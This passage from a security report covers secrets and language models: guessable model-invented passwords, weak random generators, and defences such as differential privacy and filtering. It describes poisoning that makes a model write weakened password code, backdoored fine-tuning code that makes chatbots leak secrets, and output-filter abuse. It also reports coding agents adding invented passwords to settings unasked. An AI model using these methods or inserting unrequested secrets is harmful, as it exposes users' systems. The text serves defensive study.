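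An AI agent might instead work out the rule by reasoning. It could collect some keys, guess that the last digit is a weighted sum of the others, and solve for the weights with algebra. For a key like Larkspur's, about seven suitable examples would be enough. None of these studies tried this.

Telling a model the rule is much more reliable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues described ten invented check-digit schemes to Claude Opus 5.5 in plain language. For each scheme, the model wrote a program that set the weights of a small network, and all ten networks gave the right answer for every possible input.

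### Predicting keys from a weak generator

Keys without a check digit can also follow a pattern, if the vendor made them with a poor random number generator. A simple kind, called a linear congruential generator, calculates each number from the one before:

next number = (a × current number + c) mod m

Here a, c and m are fixed, and "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) showed that transformers can learn to predict such sequences for m up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) later extended this to a harder, widely used family of generators. The number of earlier outputs the model needed for 90% accuracy grew with the square root of m, so making m four times larger only doubled that number.

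These results don't apply to generators designed for security, which are meant to prevent this kind of prediction, so a vendor that uses one faces little risk from this method. The models were also given long runs of numbers in order, whereas an attacker who finds leaked licence keys would probably have a scattered sample.

### Secrets that models invent are easy to guess

Someone setting up a new account or program may ask a model to choose a password or other secret. *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, shows why this is risky. Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The 50 responses contained only 30 different passwords, and one appeared 18 times.

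Irregular then used the entropy formula to estimate how unpredictable the passwords were. A character picked at random from a set of 70 has 6.13 bits of entropy, but the first character of Claude's passwords had only about 2.08. Over 16 characters, the total was about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random password. A similar estimate for a 20-character password from GPT-5.2 gave about 20 bits instead of 120.

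Even 27 bits probably overstates the strength of Claude's passwords, because the calculation treats each character separately although the characters depend on each other. An attacker who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time in Irregular's sample.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, didn't eliminate the repetition. At the maximum temperature, Claude still produced its most common password twice in ten attempts.

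Coding agents can usually run a proper password generator, but don't always. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but could make up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Some agents also put passwords they had made up into database settings when the user hadn't mentioned passwords.

Larger tests found the same weakness in other models, to different degrees. In 2026, GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models, and only 35% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password but still followed recognisable patterns. In 2025, the security company Kaspersky found that 88% of passwords from DeepSeek, 87% from Llama and 33% from ChatGPT were too weak to withstand a sophisticated attack.

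The problem extends to random strings in general. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six models for random strings of 16 characters. All six clearly favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on generating random numbers that follow 15 statistical patterns. When each number came from a separate request, ten models failed on every pattern.

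Some evidence suggests that models can make nearly random choices. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested chose four-digit PINs almost evenly, though even a perfectly random PIN has only 13.3 bits of entropy. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the strongest models can also produce fairly good random numbers if they use a tool or work through the steps of a random number generator.

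Knowing which model generated a secret would help an attacker, because each model's output has its own patterns. In *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), a classifier was right 92.7% of the time when identifying which of 51 models had written a list of 294 whole numbers. A password contains less information, but GitGuardian's simpler method still identified the right model in 55% of cases.

So far, few published passwords seem to come from models. GitGuardian checked 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 and classed about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, as AI-generated. It concluded that the problem is not widespread, but its criteria were deliberately strict, so it may have missed some.

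### When the model also writes the program

An invented secret works if the model also writes the program that checks it. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes 20,656 web applications that the company generated with various models. The same default secret appeared in 1,182 of them, or nearly 6%. Each model also had its own set of secrets that it used repeatedly.

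Applications use some of these secrets to sign login tokens, the data that identifies a user to a website. Invicti showed that someone who knew the secret in one application could change an ordinary customer's token into an administrator's, sign it again, and take control of the site's orders and menus. An attacker could have done this with a list of secrets that the model often used, without extracting anything from the site.

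Invicti thinks the models repeat secrets from example code in their training data. If so, the models have memorised these secrets, which start working when someone runs the new program. Invicti sells a scanner for such flaws and generated the test applications itself, so the 6% rate may not apply to programs people actually use.

None of these studies had a model make licence keys for a vendor to issue. Suppose Larkspur asked a chatbot for a batch of new keys and added them to its database. If their random part had only 20 bits, like the GPT-5.2 password, an attacker would have about a million likely keys to try instead of 2.8 trillion.

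### What poisoning could add

An attacker could use poisoned text to teach a model a key format, but would gain little, because models learn formats easily from ordinary examples and a user can paste an example into a prompt. The attacker could also publish the rule an old program uses to check keys, hoping that chatbots would use it to make keys for anyone who asked. This could spread the rule to people who can't program, but the attacker would have to know it already, and a key generator would be more reliable.

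Making a model prefer a particular default secret would be more useful to the attacker. As with the planted encryption key described earlier, no issuer could cancel the secret, so each application's owner would have to notice and replace it.

An attacker could also try to weaken the code that generates secrets. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model's fine-tuning data so that the model would add a line to password-generating code. The line was meant to limit the generator to about 1,000 possible starting points, called seeds. An attacker who knew this could generate every likely password and try them all.

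The poisoned model wrote the line in 75.8% of cases, and the clean one never did. Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a second model on the poisoned model's answers, which is a common way to make a smaller model. The second model wrote the line 88.5% of the time. As printed in the paper, the line wouldn't weaken the passwords, because it never passes the number to the generator. The result still shows that poisoning can control how a model writes security code, and that models trained on its output can pick up the same behaviour.

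Poisoning can't give a model a vendor's private signing key, because poisoned text can contain only what the attacker knows. An attacker who had the private key could sign licence keys with a short program and wouldn't need a model. Poisoning also can't add a key to the vendor's database.

The exception is a private key that the vendor has accidentally left in the training data. The attacker could try to extract it like any other secret, perhaps with the help of poison. A 256-bit private key has 64 characters in hexadecimal. If the model gave each correct character a probability of 0.9, it would print the whole key about once in 850 attempts. The attacker could also confirm the right key more easily than most secrets, because she could test each candidate on her own computer against the public key in the vendor's program.

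## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Cancelling a leaked key is the most reliable defence, because it makes every copy useless, including any that a model has memorised. Removing keys from the data before training takes little effort and also catches some planted keys. Differentially private training is the only method with a mathematical guarantee, but it makes models noticeably less accurate.

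### Cancelling the key

Ayrey advises owners to replace any key that has ever been on a public page or in a chatbot conversation. The main drawback is having to put the new key into every program that used the old one.

Someone has to notice a leaked secret before they can cancel it. Hugging Face scans every upload to its public repositories with a tool called TruffleHog and emails the uploader if it finds a secret that still works. If an organisation on its Enterprise plan uploads one of Hugging Face's own access tokens, the site cancels the token automatically.

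Even so, Ayrey's scan found 787 live Hugging Face tokens in public datasets, and 237 of them gave write access, which would let a stranger alter the owner's models or data. About 700 came from text that dataset makers had copied from elsewhere, so an alert to the uploader doesn't reach the token's owner. Ayrey also blames owners who ignore alerts.

Issuers can cancel leaked keys themselves. Truffle Security couldn't email 221,303 owners one at a time, so it sent its findings to issuers and asked them to cancel keys in bulk. Some issuers also cap spending, which limits the damage. A new OpenAI or Anthropic account can spend only $100 a month by default, though the highest caps Ayrey lists are $50,000 and $200,000.

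Cancelling a key doesn't help if a thief has already used it, and the thief in hrbrmstr's decoy experiment needed only ten seconds. It also does little for licence keys that a program checks offline. Larkspur, for example, could block a leaked key only in new releases. Planted encryption keys can't be cancelled at all, because they have no issuer.

### Removing keys before training

A developer can scan the training data for keys and replace each one with a placeholder, so the model learns to write the placeholder. This also works against some planted keys, such as the attacker's live key in the Pellow example, which a scanner can detect like any other API key. A planted encryption key is harder to catch because it may have no recognisable format.

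A defender could remove secrets from training data using the kind of search that Li and colleagues built into their attack, despite its many false matches. At the error rate they measured on 18,302 emails, removing 957 of 1,000 credentials would also blank out roughly 2,500 harmless passages, which would probably do little damage to a large dataset.

Larkspur can do better with its own licence keys, because it has a list of every key it has issued. It can search its emails for those exact strings and would miss only the keys that customers mistyped or split across lines.

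AI developers already filter their data to some extent. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google removed certain personal and other sensitive data from the text used to train its Gemma 2 models. But filters miss things, as the 28,110 live credentials in the Dolma family show, so Ayrey recommends scanning public datasets again before training on them. Rabin and colleagues also found that a cleaner dataset doesn't guarantee fewer leaks.

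### Removing duplicates

According to *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023), most developers of large models also remove repeated text. They delete exact or near copies, usually keeping one. This should reduce memorisation.

How much deduplication protects keys depends on what was repeated. Removing duplicates of the chatbot conversation that contained the Infura key would leave one copy. But the text around the Walk Score key probably varied from page to page, so a filter for long repeated passages would probably miss the short key.

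Deduplication also weakens some poisoning attacks. Tramèr and colleagues poisoned an image classifier with identical copies of the target picture, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that a duplicate filter removes these copies. The 64 text insertions used by Tramèr and colleagues would probably also be vulnerable, since they repeat the same passage.

An attacker can exploit the filter, though. Debenedetti and colleagues altered a target picture to make versions that counted as duplicates of the target but not of each other. The filter deleted nearly all of these versions if the target was in the data; otherwise they stayed in and the model learned them. By testing whether the model had learned eight such pictures, an attacker could identify 96% of the targets that were in the data, while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of those that weren't.

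They also describe a version for text that works out a missing word, such as the medical condition on a form. The attacker adds a group of passages for each possible answer, and the filter trims only the group with the correct answer. This is practical for a short list of conditions, but not for the 2.8 trillion possible values of Larkspur's key. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because they consider leaving duplicates in the data a much greater risk.

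### Screening for poison

Poison filters look for text that reads strangely or for groups of examples that are too alike. They can catch crude poison, such as the jumbled text that Bouaziz and colleagues made, but they can also remove clean text, as ParrotTrap did. Fake tutorials that read normally would be harder to catch. No one seems to have measured how well these filters find poison meant to leak or plant keys.

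Screening can also reveal who contributed data. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, gives less weight to participants who send similar updates, in case one attacker controls several of them. Debenedetti and colleagues added a participant with photos similar to those of a target participant. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold reduced the weight of both, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photos. The attacker could use this to tell whether the target was taking part with 85% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for an attacker without this clue. The test involved only five honest participants, and the attack doesn't recover the target's secrets.

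Checking the finished model for a backdoor may not work either. Li and colleagues tried a filter that removes unusual words from prompts, but they had designed their trigger to avoid it, and the attack still succeeded 99.89% of the time. An automated search for the trigger also failed.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the trained model. Imagine training a model twice, once with a certain record and once without it. In the simplest form, called pure differential privacy, every possible outcome must satisfy:

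P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At zero, the record makes no difference, and larger values allow more leakage.

Suppose the record contains a random nine-digit secret. Without the record, an attacker has a one in a billion chance of guessing it. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the attacker's chance with the record is at most about 22,000 in a billion, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. If two records contain the secret, the factor applies twice and the limit rises to about 0.49. With three records, the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer limits the attacker's chance.

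Long random keys are much better protected because they have many more possible values. At ε = 10, each copy can leak at most about 14.4 bits. The table shows the attacker's highest possible chance of guessing each secret.

| Secret | Size | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine random digits | 29.9 bits | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.49 | No limit |
| Larkspur's key | 41.4 bits | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | No limit |
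| 30 random letters and digits | 155 bits | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴³ | 9.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The 30-character key still has a useful limit of about one in 1,800 after ten copies, but none after eleven.

Copies of a secret can add up quickly in a company's data. If a customer emails Larkspur a key and the next two replies quote the message, three emails contain the key. Larkspur could treat each customer's whole correspondence as a single record, but that would require adding more noise during training.

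The guarantee holds whatever else is in the data, so an attacker can't get past it with poison she made without knowing the secret. The guarantee gives little protection against planted keys, because an attacker can publish hundreds of copies of her own key.

### How private training works

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. It first works out separately how each training example would change the weights. It then clips each of these gradients, meaning that it shortens any that are longer than a fixed limit, C. Finally, it adds random noise to the total:

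update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ number of examples

The typical size of the noise is C times a number called the noise multiplier. Clipping stops a surprising key from having an unusually large effect, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect. The developer then adds up the possible leakage over all training steps to calculate ε.

DP-SGD gives a slightly weaker guarantee than pure differential privacy because it adds a second number, δ (delta), to the limit on the attacker's chance of success. A longer key doesn't make δ smaller.

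Google pretrained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, entirely with DP-SGD. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50. They found no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages. They didn't test keys separately.

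If Larkspur's key were in one of VaultGemma's training sequences, an attacker's chance of guessing it would be at most about one in 9 billion. But Google used some documents up to seven times and counted each use as a separate record. With seven copies, the standard formula for repeated records raises the limit to about one in 47,000. With 13 copies, the formula gives no limit because of its δ term, however long the key is. A more detailed analysis of the training might give stronger limits.

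### What private training costs

Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. It answered 11% of questions correctly on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, while the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40% correctly.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many claims were correct in encyclopedia articles written by several models. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. A Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, but it has about twice as many weights.

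Private fine-tuning has smaller drawbacks overall, but it can remove much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 articles, including some about AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. On these topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% at ε = 16 and lowered it to 31.6% at ε = 8. It didn't noticeably damage what the model already knew.

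Li and colleagues similarly found that DP-SGD at ε = 4 stopped their attack completely, but removed more than half the benefit of fine-tuning when the model had to learn a new skill. They don't break this loss down by task. They point out that hostile model code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off, so DP-SGD isn't a dependable defence against their attack.

A company could miss the loss of accuracy if it only checked how well the model predicts text. On many science topics, the privately fine-tuned GPT-J predicted the articles better than the ordinary version but got more facts wrong.

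This drawback is hard to avoid, because DP-SGD treats a rare fact much like a key. In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. Without DP-SGD, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. With DP-SGD at ε = 13 or below, it didn't learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total.

DP-SGD may protect a repeated key much better in practice than its guarantee suggests, since the guarantee would become too weak to be useful long before 900 copies. But this test only measured the probability of the correct answer, and an attacker who compares many candidates might detect a weaker trace of the key.

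The guarantee can also be wrong if another step changes the data before training. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of one picture, removed duplicates, and then trained with DP-SGD. The presence of that one picture decided whether many others were kept, so it had far more influence than the privacy calculation allowed for. When the stated ε was 3, the true value was at least 22. For a nine-digit secret, an ε of 3 limits an attacker's chance of recovering it to one in 50 million, while an ε of 22 sets no limit.

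### Can an attacker get past it by comparing losses?

Al Mamun and colleagues claim to recover a secret despite DP-SGD, using the model they had poisoned by changing its training objective. DP-SGD stopped the model from printing the secret, so they compared losses instead. They scored each candidate as follows:

score = (average loss of slightly altered versions − loss of the candidate) ÷ loss of the candidate

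If a candidate has a loss of 2 and its altered versions average 12, the score is 5. A number that the model hasn't memorised should have about the same loss as its altered versions, so its score should be close to 0.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small with one nine-digit number:

| Noise multiplier | ε | Loss on unseen text | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | 51st to 100th |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | 51st to 100th |
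| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 6th to 50th |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 2nd to 5th |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 1st |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 1st |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. The result therefore shows that a tiny amount of noise doesn't protect a secret, but not that the attack defeats differential privacy.

The result at ε = 10 is hard to interpret because the text of the paper doesn't give the number of candidates ranked. The secret's score was below the average for the false candidates. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of the candidates would have scored higher. A place in the top 100 would then suggest a list of no more than about 130, which would make that rank no better than chance.

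This explanation doesn't fit the result for models without poison, where the secret never ranked in the top 100. That would be surprising with such a short list. The paper gives no scores for those models, so it is difficult to tell why.

If an attacker ranked all billion possible numbers, a secret that appeared once in the training data would reach the top 100 in at most about 0.2% of cases, provided the guarantee applied. A shorter list helps only if it includes the right number, so a real attacker would have to score every possible number or find some other way to narrow them down.

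It is also unclear whether the guarantee covered the altered training objective, because the paper doesn't explain how clipping and noise were applied to the part that raises the loss on the decoys. The guarantee would still hold for the victim's record if the software clipped that record's gradient separately and added the full amount of noise, unless someone had used the secret to choose the decoys, because the decoys would then contain information about it.

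Al Mamun and colleagues argue that enough noise to stop their attack makes the model useless, and its loss of 4.81 is very poor compared with 0.68 for the best model without poison. But small batches may explain part of this. DP-SGD adds noise to the total gradient for each batch, so each example's share of the noise is smaller in a larger batch. Their main tests used 64 examples per batch, while VaultGemma used about 518,000. If they kept the same batch size for the DP-SGD test, each example's share of the noise at ε = 10 was about 5,000 times larger than VaultGemma's.

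### Removing a key from a finished model

Unlearning is meant to remove a memorised string without retraining the model from scratch. A common approach is to train the model a little more, raising the loss on the string while keeping the loss low on ordinary text. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) proposes using unlearning to erase sensitive strings from code models.

To unlearn a key, the developer has to know which string to remove, and a different prompt might still make the model output it. If unlearning raises the key's loss far above that of other random strings, an attacker who can see probabilities might pick it out as the least likely candidate. The developer also can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

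Sinha and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data and doesn't erase secrets the model memorised in pretraining, so it can't replace unlearning.

Cancelling an API key is simpler and more certain than making the model unlearn it. Unlearning makes more sense for secrets that nobody can cancel, such as licence keys checked offline.

### Filtering the output

An output filter checks what the model writes before the user sees it. One type blocks any passage that matches the training data. GitHub's Copilot had an optional filter of this kind when Debenedetti and colleagues tested it in 2023. Such filters can miss slightly altered copies, and they can reveal the text they are meant to protect.

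Suppose a filter protects Larkspur's script, and the attacker knows the text just before the key. She guesses the first character and gets the model to repeat her guess after that text. If the model can't write it, the filter has probably blocked it because the guess was right. She then tries the next character. With 36 possibilities for each of the eight characters, she needs at most 288 tests, compared with up to 2.8 trillion if she guessed whole keys.

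Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on 1,000 long private keys. They put the keys in the filter but never trained the models on them, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The attack still recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of about 340,000 queries. A developer who adds such a filter could therefore expose keys that the model would never have leaked.

A filter that blocks every string in a known key format doesn't have this problem, because its decisions don't depend on the training data. But it would block some harmless examples and miss keys without a distinctive format.

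Attackers can also disguise the output. Li and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that checks text for unsafe content. It let through 23% of the stolen secrets in plain form and 94% when the attack had scrambled them before the target model memorised them. A filter that looks for key formats would also struggle with scrambled secrets.

Limiting how many queries a user can make would slow some attacks. It would do more against the attack on output filters, which needs hundreds of thousands of queries, than against Li and colleagues' attack, which needs little more than one per secret.

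### Refusing to run a supplier's code

Li and colleagues recommend that developers stop running model code from suppliers by default. This blocks their attack, but it also rules out many popular models unless the developer can get the code from a trusted source. According to a 2026 study they cite, none of five major model-sharing platforms isolates such code when it runs. Isolation wouldn't stop this attack, because the chatbot reveals the secrets later, in its answers.

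Checking code before running it is less reliable than refusing to run it. Four security scanners found nothing wrong with the attack code. Li and colleagues also had two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, review it a total of 30 times, and neither recognised the attack. They asked the models for a general safety check and did not ask about hidden data theft. One published review rated the code's changes to the gradients as a high risk, but described them as a possible cause of training failures. A human engineer who followed up that warning might have found the attack.

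Developers can also look for signs of the attack during training. It made training 13.8% slower and concentrated its changes in the later layers of the model. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how much each layer changes, but they haven't tested whether this would catch the attack. Freezing the last eight blocks of layers didn't stop the attack, which used earlier layers instead and still recovered 99.8% of the secrets.
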